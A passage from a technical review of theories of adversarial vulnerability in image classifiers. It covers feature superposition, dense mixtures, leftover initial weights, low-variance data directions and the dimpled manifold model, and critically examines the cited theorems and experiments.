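Suppose six classes have one input each and share two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly like the corners of a hexagon. The input is 1 for class 1 and 0 for the others. To move the example towards class 2, the formula changes the six inputs in the proportions −1, 1, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The largest changes are to the inputs for classes 3 and 6, not classes 1 and 2. A perturbation of length 0.29 ties the scores of classes 1 and 2, although the input for class 1 is still 0.92 and no other input is above 0.17. If inputs can't go below zero, the required length rises to 0.38. Without compression, it would be 0.71, and the inputs for classes 1 and 2 would then be equal.

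PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A version with ReLUs on the scores gave the same averages for the two larger sizes. This agreement isn't strong evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network, and a gradient attack on a linear network should follow it whether or not the features overlap.

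The experiments that vary compression are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. When they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs alone. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell steadily as they packed in more classes:

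| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The 92.0% for the uncompressed network seems inconsistent with the 1,000 failed attempts, although mistakes on unperturbed inputs could account for part of the difference.

The same formula predicts that attacks should transfer between two networks with the same overlaps, because rotating all the directions together leaves every overlap, and so the best attacks, unchanged. Transfer also has other explanations. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the overlaps were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. When inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and an attack on one fooled another 5% of the time. This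 rose to 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when the correlations determined the whole arrangement.

### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer of $m$ units just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how much the perturbation changed each class's score with the change predicted from the overlaps, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. They left out the source and target classes because those would agree automatically. The average correlation fell from 0.89 with 2 units to 0.16 with 10 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100 on CIFAR-100. ResNet-50 and a third architecture showed the same trend.

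Part of this trend follows from how the comparison works. A perturbation that moves the narrow layer by $\Delta h$ changes the score of class $c$ by about $w_c \cdot \Delta h$. The correlation is therefore high whenever $\Delta h$ points roughly along $w_t - w_s$, and in two dimensions an attack has few other directions to take. With ten units and ten classes whose weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, the predicted change in the other eight scores is close to zero, which leaves little to correlate. The result shows that overlaps determine which other scores an attack disturbs, but not that they make the attack easier.

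The accuracy figures suggest that overlap between class directions in the last layer isn't the main cause of the network's vulnerability. Widening that layer from 2 to 10 units cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under a PGD attack of 2/255 only rose from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 58% to 89%, so the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence against another explanation, low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width. Features in earlier layers might still overlap, and this experiment didn't change those layers.

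They also trained transformers without a narrow layer and increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of principal components holding 95% of the variance of the internal representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability by accident. However, they report only the correlation for this test, not whether the networks became easier to fool.

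Evidence from larger models is preliminary. Stevinson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine the image encoder of a CLIP model, which is trained to match pictures with text. The autoencoders had 49,152 features for 768 dimensions. If these are the network's true features, there are 64 per dimension, and the earlier formula implies that an attacker's typical leverage is at least 8. But the formula assumes that the attacker can adjust every feature separately, which changing pixels doesn't allow. When they replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, most attacks still worked, and accuracy on attacked images rose from zero to only 1 or 2% in the early and middle layers and 11% in the last one tested. Most attacks must therefore alter features that the autoencoder represents, since discarding everything else didn't stop them. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture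 that their mechanism persists in the largest models, but they haven't tested whether it explains attacks there.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but don't claim that it is necessary. Results from simpler classifiers indicate that it isn't. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model computes a single score from 784 pixels, so it doesn't need to pack features together, yet it was just as easy to fool.

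### Dense mixtures without a shortage of room

Small unwanted weights can also accumulate when there is room for every feature. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved this in *Feature Purification* for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, whose biases follow a fixed schedule during training. The images follow the sparse model $x = Mz$, where the atoms in $M$ are at right angles to each other and there are as many atoms as input dimensions. Only about $k$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum $w^{*} \cdot z$ with weights of similar size.

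After ordinary training, many hidden units have each learned one atom, but each also has a tiny weight on nearly all the others, at most about $k/n$ for $n$ dimensions. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a dense mixture. The mixture arises because each step of gradient descent adds to the weights whatever correlates with the label on average, and every atom correlates with the label a little.

With 10,000 dimensions and about 28 active atoms, the tiny weights might be 0.0028. An image of length 1 then changes a unit's input by only about 0.003 through these weights, because few atoms are active and their effects have random signs. A perturbation of length 1 spread over all the atoms, with matching signs, changes that input by 0.28. The arithmetic is the same as for interference, but here gradient descent adds the weights even when the layer has room for separate features, so widening the layer wouldn't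 remove them.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a perturbation along the mixture fools the trained network on almost every input, and that its direction doesn't depend on the particular network. This holds even with unlimited training data, so overfitting can't be the cause. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures while leaving most of each unit's weights unchanged, which they call "purification". They also prove that the resulting network withstands any perturbation of the same size, even if training used only a simple one-step attack.

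The theorem is less striking at realistic sizes. In the highlighted case, $k = n^{0.36}$, which is 18 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. No classifier can withstand perturbations much longer than $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.24 for a signal of length about 1. The theorem shows that the ordinary network fails at a length smaller by a factor of $k^{10c}$, where $c$ is a small constant. If $c$ is 0.001, the factor is 1.03, so the proof establishes fragility to perturbations nearly a quarter as long as the signal. DeepFool fooled a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations only 2.3% as long as the input.

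Their experiments suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, then continued with adversarial training, which raised robust accuracy from zero to over 42% and lowered clean accuracy from over 80% to over 65%. Most units' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before. A small change to existing features was therefore enough to make the network substantially more robust, but the similarity of the weights doesn't by itself show that what changed was a dense mixture.

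### Feature compression

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses "compression" in another sense. A good classifier should respond to changes along the straight line from an image to the nearest image of another class. If the gradient of the difference between the two class scores makes an angle $\theta$ with that line, only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the gradient's length acts along the line, while an attacker can follow the gradient itself. When the gradient has roughly the same length throughout, the attacker has to move the image only about $\cos\theta$ times as far as the best classifier would require.

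One of their theorems takes $n$ random points in $n$ dimensions, each with its own label. A classifier that picks the nearest of these points withstands perturbations of length up to about $\sqrt{n/2}$, which is 39 for $n = 3{,}072$. They compare this with a linear network whose score at each training point is exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. The weights for a class must be at right angles to all the other classes' points, so only the component of the class's own point in that direction contributes to its score. This component typically has length about 1, while the whole point has length about 55 for the same $n$. A perturbation of length about 2 is enough to change the network's decision, however large $n$ is.

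Requiring exact scores causes this fragility. A linear classifier could instead use each training point as the template for its own class. Random points in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the right class would still score highest by a wide margin, and the boundary would be almost as far away as for the nearest-point classifier. Ordinary training with a classification loss doesn't require the wrong classes to score exactly zero.

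The theory was tested on 18 small linear networks with 12 inputs, trained on a related task. It predicted that they would withstand, on average, perturbations 0.33 times as large as the best classifier could, and the measured value was 0.36. The evidence from images is more limited. Gao and colleagues turned five handwritten 7s into 1s by erasing part of the stroke, and took half the distance between the two versions as the largest perturbation the best classifier could withstand. The adversarial perturbations they found were 0.25 to 0.82 times that size, while the cosines were between 0.22 and 0.33. Gao and colleagues suggest that the attack may have missed the smallest perturbation in some cases.

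For four ImageNet photographs of spaniels, the size of the attack was 3 to 4% of the distance to the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. But the photographs also differ in background and pose, so this distance overstates how far a spaniel is from the nearest image that a person would call a hound.

For linear classifiers, the angle $\theta$ is the same kind of tilt that Tanay and Griffin described, measured from the line between the classes. A small $\cos\theta$ describes how a fragile boundary is oriented, so calling it the root cause doesn't explain why ordinary training would produce such an angle.

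## Why does training leave a network sensitive in directions the data never use?

A decision boundary can tilt, with no loss of accuracy, towards directions in which the data don't vary. Melamed and colleagues trace this tilt to the network's random initial weights. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight only if the input it multiplies is sometimes non-zero. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are black (zero) in every training image, so in a fully connected network the weights on these pixels keep their random initial values throughout training. These weights affect the output when an attacker brightens the corners.

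Suppose a linear classifier has 10,001 inputs. The first is 50 in one class and −50 in the other, and the rest are always zero. Every weight starts at +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Training raises the first weight to 0.06, which gives a score of 3 and a probability of 95% for the right class. The other 10,000 weights don't change, because their inputs are always zero. An attacker can move each unused input by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers it by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3, to the decision boundary. This perturbation has length 3, while an attacker who could change only the first input would have to move it by 50.

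Leftover weights do harm when the inputs are large compared with the scores that training produces. If the first input were 1 or −1, training would have to raise its weight to 3, and changing that input by 1 would be a smaller attack than one that uses the leftover weights.

The same thing happens in the first layer of a ReLU network of any depth, if that layer is fully connected. The gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's weights is a multiple of the input, so if every training image lies in a subspace, no update has a component outside it. The subspace can lie at any angle to the pixel axes, because Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after any rotation. The argument covers gradient descent with or without mini-batches, but not optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately and can push an update out of the subspace.

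### A large gradient, and an actual perturbation

Melamed and colleagues proved two theorems about a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x),$$

whose sign decides between two classes. The hidden weights start with variance $1/n$, and the output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. The data lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, which leaves $\ell = n - d$ unused directions. If $a$ of the hidden units are active at $x$, the part of the gradient that lies in the unused directions has length at least

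$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. The corresponding upper bound is only twice as large.

In CIFAR-10, 216 components hold 95% of the variance. If they held all of it, $\ell$ would be 2,856, and with half the units active the gradient would have length at least 0.48. If the network were also linear around the image, a perturbation of length 2.1 would be enough to reduce an output of 1 to zero. An input of this size whose values are all about 1 has length 55, so the perturbation would be about 4% as long.

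But the network isn't linear, because ReLUs switch on and off as the input moves. The other theorem therefore constructs a perturbation explicitly. It adds up the unused parts of all the hidden units' weight vectors, with signs chosen so that units favouring the current class receive less input and the rest receive more. This works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the terms hardly disturb one another. The length of the perturbation is at most

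$$8\sqrt2\,|N(x)|\cdot\frac{m}{a'}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ell}},$$

where $a'$ is the number of active units that favour the other class. The theorem requires far more unused directions than hidden units:

$$\ell \ge 32\,(m-1)\ln(m^2 n).$$

For inputs the size of CIFAR images, this condition allows at most 8 hidden units. If the output is 1 and a quarter of the units are active and favour the other class, the guaranteed perturbation has length 47, while the input has length 55. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that length is longer than the vector for a mid-grey image. The guarantee also holds with a probability of only 91%.

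The theorem becomes stronger as inputs grow, because its bound on the perturbation depends on the output and hardly at all on $n$, while the length of the input grows like $\sqrt n$. For 224 by 224 colour images that use equally few directions, the condition allows about 200 hidden units, and the perturbation has length 45, compared with 388 for the input. This assumes that the output stays small. Melamed and colleagues argue that the output can't exceed the order of $\ln^2 n$ for the images with the smallest margin, because at that size the loss is so close to zero that training practically stops. At CIFAR size $\ln^2 n$ is 64, so the argument doesn't guarantee a small output there, although real outputs are usually much smaller than 64.

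Their experiments are better evidence for small networks. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on seven points spaced along a diagonal line in the plane. The learned boundary separated the points correctly but ran so close to the line that a small step off it changed the predicted class. A five-layer network behaved similarly. These experiments trained every layer, a case the theorems don't cover.

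### Networks that have never been trained

The leftover weights come from a network that was already fragile at initialization. With random weights of variance $1/n$, a linear classifier gives an input $x$ a score of only about $\|x\|/\sqrt n$, because most of the terms in the sum cancel. The weight vector has length about 1, so the decision boundary is typically only $1/\sqrt n$ times the input's length away, or 1.8% of that length for a CIFAR-size input.

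*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) recounts how researchers extended this result to deep networks. Daniely and Shacham proved it for random ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues removed that restriction for two-layer networks and showed that a single gradient step finds the perturbation. Bartlett and colleagues extended this to deeper networks whose layer widths don't differ exponentially, and Montanari and Wu removed the condition on width.

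Daniely extended the result to convolutional networks. The proof uses the fact that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's random weights. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, a random network gives each of the two answers on half of the rotated copies of an image. In many dimensions, almost every copy is close to one with the opposite answer. If the input has $c$ channels at each position, with $c$ even, a perturbation of at most $\tau/\sqrt{c-2}$ times the input's length changes the sign of the output with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$. The perturbation can be shorter if the channels vary independently across positions.

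For a fully connected network on inputs of CIFAR size, all 3,072 values count as channels, and the theorem gives a perturbation of at most 12% of the input's length with probability one half. But in a convolutional network, a colour photograph has only three channels. Even with four, the smallest even number for which the formula works, the bound at the same probability is more than twice the length of the image. The version for ReLU networks also needs many channels, so neither result gives a useful bound for a convolutional network that takes ordinary photographs as input.

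All these theorems are about changing the prediction of an untrained network, which hasn't yet learned to predict correctly. Training makes the scores larger and aligns the weights with the data, and either change could move the decision boundary farther from the inputs. But training doesn't change the weights along directions the data never use, so the weights there keep their random starting values.

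### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the sensitivity comes from leftover initial weights, starting with smaller ones should reduce it. The gradient in the unused directions is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights. For inputs the size of CIFAR images, dividing that standard deviation by 78 reduces the gradient to at most 0.018. By the linear estimate, a perturbation would then have to be about as long as the input to bring an output of 1 to zero.

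L2 regularisation, or weight decay, has the same effect more gradually. It multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Training on the data offsets this shrinkage only for the weights the data use, so the others keep shrinking. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, which are common settings for image networks, an unused weight shrinks by a factor of 78 in about 87,000 steps, or around 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

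Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks. One dataset was random points on a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions, and the other was MNIST digits projected onto their first 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasing factors and ran a PGD attack on 200 points. Smaller weights increased the perturbation needed when the attack could move in any direction and when it had to stay outside the data subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace. The projection matters because it removes the small variations that real digits have in the other directions.

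*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) also found that larger starting weights reduced robustness in classifiers that sorted academic papers in two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer. The trend appeared with both uniform and orthogonal starting weights. The experiment varied the overall size of the starting weights, so it doesn't show that unused directions were responsible.

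Standard training of image networks already includes weight decay about as strong as in the calculation above, which should remove much of what is left of the starting weights. The networks remain easy to fool, so leftover starting weights are unlikely to be the main cause. Stronger weight decay may also have a drawback, since Stevinson and colleagues suspect that it increases interference between features.

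### Directions that the data barely use

Real images have few directions with exactly zero variance. The last 5% of CIFAR-10's variance is spread over 2,856 principal components, and training can adjust the weights in those directions. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) analyzes a linear model whose data vary slightly, with standard deviation $\sigma$, in directions unrelated to the target. With enough data, gradient descent takes time proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ to settle the weights in those directions.

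The 2,856 directions in CIFAR-10 that the earlier calculation counted as unused have an average standard deviation of 0.058. In linear regression with a step size of 0.01, a weight in a direction with that standard deviation settles in roughly 30,000 steps, or 75 passes through the data, which is within the length of an ordinary training run. A direction that varies only through rounding to whole grey levels has a standard deviation of 0.0011, and its weight would take more than 80 million steps to settle. Treating weights as fixed is therefore a good approximation for directions that vary only through rounding, but not for many of the 2,856. Mini-batches may shorten these times, because He and colleagues found that the slowest rates can then scale with $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$.

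Nor do the weights necessarily settle at zero. With $N$ training examples, chance correlations between the target and the irrelevant variation lead to a weight of up to about

$$\frac{C}{\sigma\sqrt N},$$

where $C$ is small if a linear function fits the target well. For 50,000 images and variation at the level of rounding error, this is about $4C$, while the starting weights are typically 0.018. Unless $C$ is tiny, training to completion would make the model more sensitive in these directions, and stopping early protects it. Only when $N$ is much larger than $1/\sigma^2$, here about 830,000, does the data itself push the weight close to zero.

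Adding noise to the training images raises $\sigma$, which speeds up learning and makes the final weight smaller. He et al. point out that the noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary data. In their experiments, ReLU networks needed many more examples than linear ones before noise reduced the sensitivity.

### Would longer training remove the problem?

Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover starting weights matter only because training stops too soon. On data that a network can classify perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the useful weights grow, so they grow without limit. The leftover weights stay fixed and eventually become negligible in comparison. This is correct if training continues indefinitely, but it can take an extremely long time. In the example with 10,001 inputs, the score grows like the logarithm of the training time. Raising it from 3 to 30, which would make the perturbation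 an attacker needs ten times as long, takes about 500 billion times as many steps.

Their own explanation doesn't rely on the starting weights. They assume that the data form $k$ clusters, each with a $d$-dimensional signal, and that each cluster also has a random shift in all $n$ dimensions. The shift is the same for every point in a cluster, so it acts as a clue to the label. A trained network puts weight on it, and an attacker can then imitate the shift of another class. Let $g = n - d$ be the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the shift in each coordinate. For classes with equal numbers of clusters, perturbations perpendicular to the signal need at most about

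$$\|\delta\|_2 \lesssim \frac{d}{\tau\sqrt{kg}}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \lesssim \frac{d\sqrt{\log g}}{g\tau},$$

up to constant factors.

If the total length of the shift stays fixed as $n$ grows, the Euclidean bound falls towards a constant and the $\ell_\infty$ bound towards zero. The $\ell_\infty$ bound falls further mostly because a perturbation of fixed length can be spread over more and more inputs.

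The theorem's assumptions require unrealistically high dimensions. The cluster centres must be nearly perpendicular, and their squared length $d$ must greatly exceed a term of order $\sqrt d\,\ln d$. If the constant in that term were 1, even two clusters would need an intrinsic dimension of over 50,000, while the estimates for CIFAR-10 range from 7 to about 100.

In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, Haldar and colleagues nevertheless found the predicted trend. As they increased the ambient dimension, a smaller Euclidean perturbation was enough to reduce accuracy to 10%, and a larger share of that perturbation lay outside the signal's subspace. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly. This is consistent with the results of Melamed and colleagues, because the extra dimensions in these simulations carry information about the label and training rebuilds the weights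 on them.

In the experiment with grey frames around MNIST digits, the Euclidean perturbation needed to change the prediction also shrank as the frame grew, then levelled off. The frame gives no clue to the label, but its pixels have the value 0.5 rather than zero, so training changes their weights. Together, these weights act like an extra bias that the attacker can adjust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that larger inputs were easier to attack across many datasets and architectures, but they leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

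### Faint features that the classifier needs

Projecting images onto their main principal components doesn't remove the vulnerability in practice, which suggests that unused directions are not the whole problem. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) start from this observation in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They suggest that some low-variance directions are needed to tell the classes apart, and that gradient descent learns them too slowly.

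Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having a beak distinguishes the rest, although this feature varies much less numerically. The large variance in wing length forces gradient descent to take small steps, so it learns to use the beak slowly. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the number of steps needed to learn the lower-variance feature grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviations. If the standard deviation of wing length is 100 times as large, the beak takes about 10,000 times as many steps. In the meantime, the classifier can separate all the training data with a boundary that passes very close to some of it. Unlike the earlier mechanism, which puts too much weight on an irrelevant feature, this one puts too little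 weight on a useful feature that varies little.

This explanation predicts that robustness should keep improving long after accuracy has stopped. One study tested this by training small convolutional networks on MNIST for 1,000 passes through the data, although the loss was close to zero after about ten. With a second-order method, which adapts the step size to each direction, accuracy under a PGD attack with perturbations of up to 0.3 reached about 80%, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with Adam gave about 60% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255, more than early adversarial training achieved. Robustness didn't improve in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer during training.

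These figures are hard to trust without a stronger attack. Prolonged training makes the scores very large, and Croce and Hein found that large scores can make the gradient vanish. This would produce the same rising curve even if the distance to the boundary didn't change. The paper reports only PGD attacks, so we can't tell whether the curve rises because the gradient vanishes or because the distance changes.

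### How much data does adversarial training need?

Adversarial training adds perturbed images, which don't stay in the data's subspace, so weights that ordinary training leaves unchanged begin to receive gradients. Haldar and colleagues attribute its success to the perturbations thickening the data until it fills all $n$ dimensions. But a set with more dimensions takes more examples to cover.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, study this difficulty in terms of the codimension, $n - d$. A classifier that withstands perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ must correctly label every point in a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around each class's manifold. They model adversarial training as guaranteeing correct answers only inside balls around the training points.

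These balls fill very little of the tube. Suppose a class is a flat two-dimensional sheet, with training points on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover it. The balls then fill at most a fraction $\pi/n$ of the tube of the same radius, which is 0.6% for $n = 500$. For a class with 20 intrinsic dimensions and 3,072 inputs, the fraction is about $10^{-20}$.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, avoids this problem. Moving an input at right angles to a flat class adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point in that class, so the move doesn't change which of those points is closest. For two parallel flat classes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the ball-based method needs at least $2^{d/2}$ times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier for the same robustness, which is a factor of about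 1,000 when $d = 20$.

One experiment used two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. Balls of radius 1 around 450 training points covered both squares. A network trained adversarially with perturbations of length up to 1 still failed at smaller ones, and the perturbations needed to fool it shrank as the codimension rose. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors on the same data. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points made the network more robust, but it still didn't match nearest neighbours with 450. High codimension therefore makes a classifier fragile only if the classifier also responds to the unused directions, as networks do.

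The estimate of how many examples adversarial training needs is probably too pessimistic for images. It assumes the network could do anything outside the balls, but real networks remain partly robust on new images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 75% accuracy on test images under AutoAttack. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are also vulnerable. On MNIST, an attack designed for them fooled them but not an adversarially trained network. They kept 78% accuracy on perturbed digits that reduced the network's accuracy to zero, but that attack had targeted the network.

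### Curved data and convolutional layers

If the data lie on a flat subspace, the same directions are unused at every image, but on a curved manifold, a direction perpendicular to the data at one image may be one in which the data vary at another. For example, in the row of 100 pixels with a single white one, every pixel is white in some image, so training changes all 100 weights even though the intrinsic dimension is 1. Leftover weights therefore depend on the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains all the data.

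Melamed and colleagues ask, as an open problem, under what conditions a network trained on data from a curved manifold has a small adversarial perturbation perpendicular to the manifold at a given image. Their proof doesn't apply here because it requires the weights in the perpendicular directions to be random, and on a curved manifold other training images will have changed those weights.

Convolutional layers raise a similar difficulty even for flat data. A filter is applied to small patches of the image, so training leaves its weights unchanged only in directions that no patch uses. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and patches from thousands of photographs vary in all 27 directions, though much less in some than in others. The first layer can still learn slowly in directions where the patches vary little, but there is no direction in which its weights keep their starting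 values because the data never use it.

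## Do adversarial examples lie on or off the data manifold?

If training leaves a network sensitive to changes in directions in which the data barely vary, the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification should move an image off the data manifold. Adversarial examples would then be a separate problem from the network's errors on ordinary test images. An adversarial example on the manifold, however, would be an ordinary image that the network misclassifies.

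### Splitting a perturbation in two

Nobody has an equation for the manifold of natural images, so experimenters use a generative model as a stand-in. The simplest is an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into a code of $k$ numbers and whose decoder turns the code back into an image. The decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions. Changing each number in the code slightly gives $k$ directions along the surface, which together span a flat tangent space. Any perturbation is then the sum of a part inside this space and a part perpendicular to it:

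$$\delta = \delta_{\text{on}} + \delta_{\text{off}}.$$

For example, in the set of three-pixel images whose last two pixels are equal, the perturbation (1, 2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1, 1), which keeps an image in the set, and (0, 1, −1), which moves it out of the set.

Another method restricts the attack itself. The attacker either removes the part of each gradient step that is perpendicular to the manifold or searches over codes, so that every candidate is an image the decoder can produce.

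Errors in the generative model affect both methods. If the code has too few numbers, some natural variation falls outside the surface and counts as off-manifold. If the decoder can produce unnatural images, an attack can count as on-manifold when it isn't. The model may also fail to reproduce the image under attack. If a photograph already lies 5 units from the surface, its distance after a perturbation of length 0.3 is little help in judging whether the attack moved it off the true manifold.

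### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) combine the off-manifold view with an account of how training shapes the decision boundary in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They trained a small network on clusters of red and blue points lying on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube. The resulting boundary was nearly horizontal, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. It stayed close to the whole sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. An attacker can therefore push a red point across the boundary with a short vertical step off the sheet, without moving it sideways to the nearest blue cluster.

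They argue that training has two phases. In the fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves close to the sheet because most corrections push it towards points on the wrong side. In the slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends gently around the clusters. If the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples are enough to classify the points confidently, but small perturbations also become effective. These perturbations look like noise because they point away from the natural images of the target class.

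On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples. Moving sideways along the manifold then becomes a relatively shorter way to cross the boundary, which would explain why perturbations that fool robust networks partly resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues also apply the model to networks that train on adversarial images with the wrong labels yet learn to classify ordinary images. The attack shifts each training image just across the first network's boundary, so a second network that fits the shifted images and their new labels ends up with nearly the same boundary.

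To look for clinging in a real classifier, they tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell within the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But it was already small before training, as the theorems on random networks would suggest, and distance alone doesn't determine the boundary's orientation.

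Their evidence about direction comes from restricted PGD attacks. The autoencoders encoded each image as 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the increase in length we would expect if the tangent space were a random subspace of the same dimension.

| Dataset | Unrestricted length | Off-manifold length | On-manifold length | On-manifold increase | Increase for a random subspace |
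|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The on-manifold perturbations were also easier to interpret. One turned a plane towards a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings.

### Would a random direction do the same?

The last column uses the $\sqrt{n/k}$ rule that Fawzi and colleagues found for random subspaces. Godfrey also studied attacks restricted to a subspace in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023), including attacks that could change only randomly chosen pixel values in an ImageNet classifier's input. For a linear classifier, Godfrey proves that the shortest adversarial perturbation within a subspace has length $|g(x)|/\|U^{\top}w\|_2$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit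 vectors that span the subspace. The increase in length therefore depends only on how much of the weight vector lies in the subspace.

Compared with this baseline, the on-manifold directions aren't especially hard to attack. They were about twice as useful to the attacker as random directions on MNIST and slightly more useful on ImageNet. They were less useful only on CIFAR-10, where the on-manifold attack took steps of length 1.2 and so may have overshot the boundary. The off-manifold attack did almost as well as the unrestricted one because it could still use 2,944 of the 3,072 dimensions. Forbidding 128 random directions would also lengthen the perturbation by only about 2%.

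Shamir and colleagues also split the perturbations from unrestricted attacks into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The whole perturbation was 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as long as its on-manifold part on the three datasets, close to the increases in the table. The two results are hardly independent, because if the network is nearly linear around the image, both measure how much of the gradient lies in the tangent space. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that most vectors are almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. In the abstract of their first version, they emphasised that perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold, but in the revised abstract they emphasised the two phases of training. Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, also disagreed with the model in a 2021 video. He published replication code and discussed a "stretchy feature model"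 as another way to picture the problem.

The autoencoders are another weakness. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder, trained only on planes and cars, produced reconstructions that were on average 7.88 away from the original image, or 26 times the length of the unrestricted attack. Reconstructing from 98 principal components would typically give an error of only about 4.4. The paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would mean an average distance of at most 0.55. That contradicts the 7.88 figure, but with either figure, the tangent space belongs to a point farther from the image than the adversarial example is.

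The experiments show that these networks respond to off-manifold directions, because a classifier that ignored them would be immune to the off-manifold attack. But the networks seem to be about as sensitive in a typical off-manifold direction as in an on-manifold one, and there are many more off-manifold directions. This is a weaker claim than saying that training makes the scores especially steep perpendicular to the data. In the cube, training can change the first-layer weights on height only because every point on the sheet has height 0.5 rather than zero. The same applies to the grey frames around MNIST digits.

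### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The manifold of real images is unknown, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, constructed a dataset with a known one. The dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine the 28 by 28 image.

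They attacked classifiers with PGD, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and then searched for the closest image on the manifold with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at right angles. Random noise would do the same if the manifold were flat over that distance. It would end up at 99.6% of its own length from the manifold, because only 6 of the 784 dimensions lie along it.

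Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the code $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big).$$

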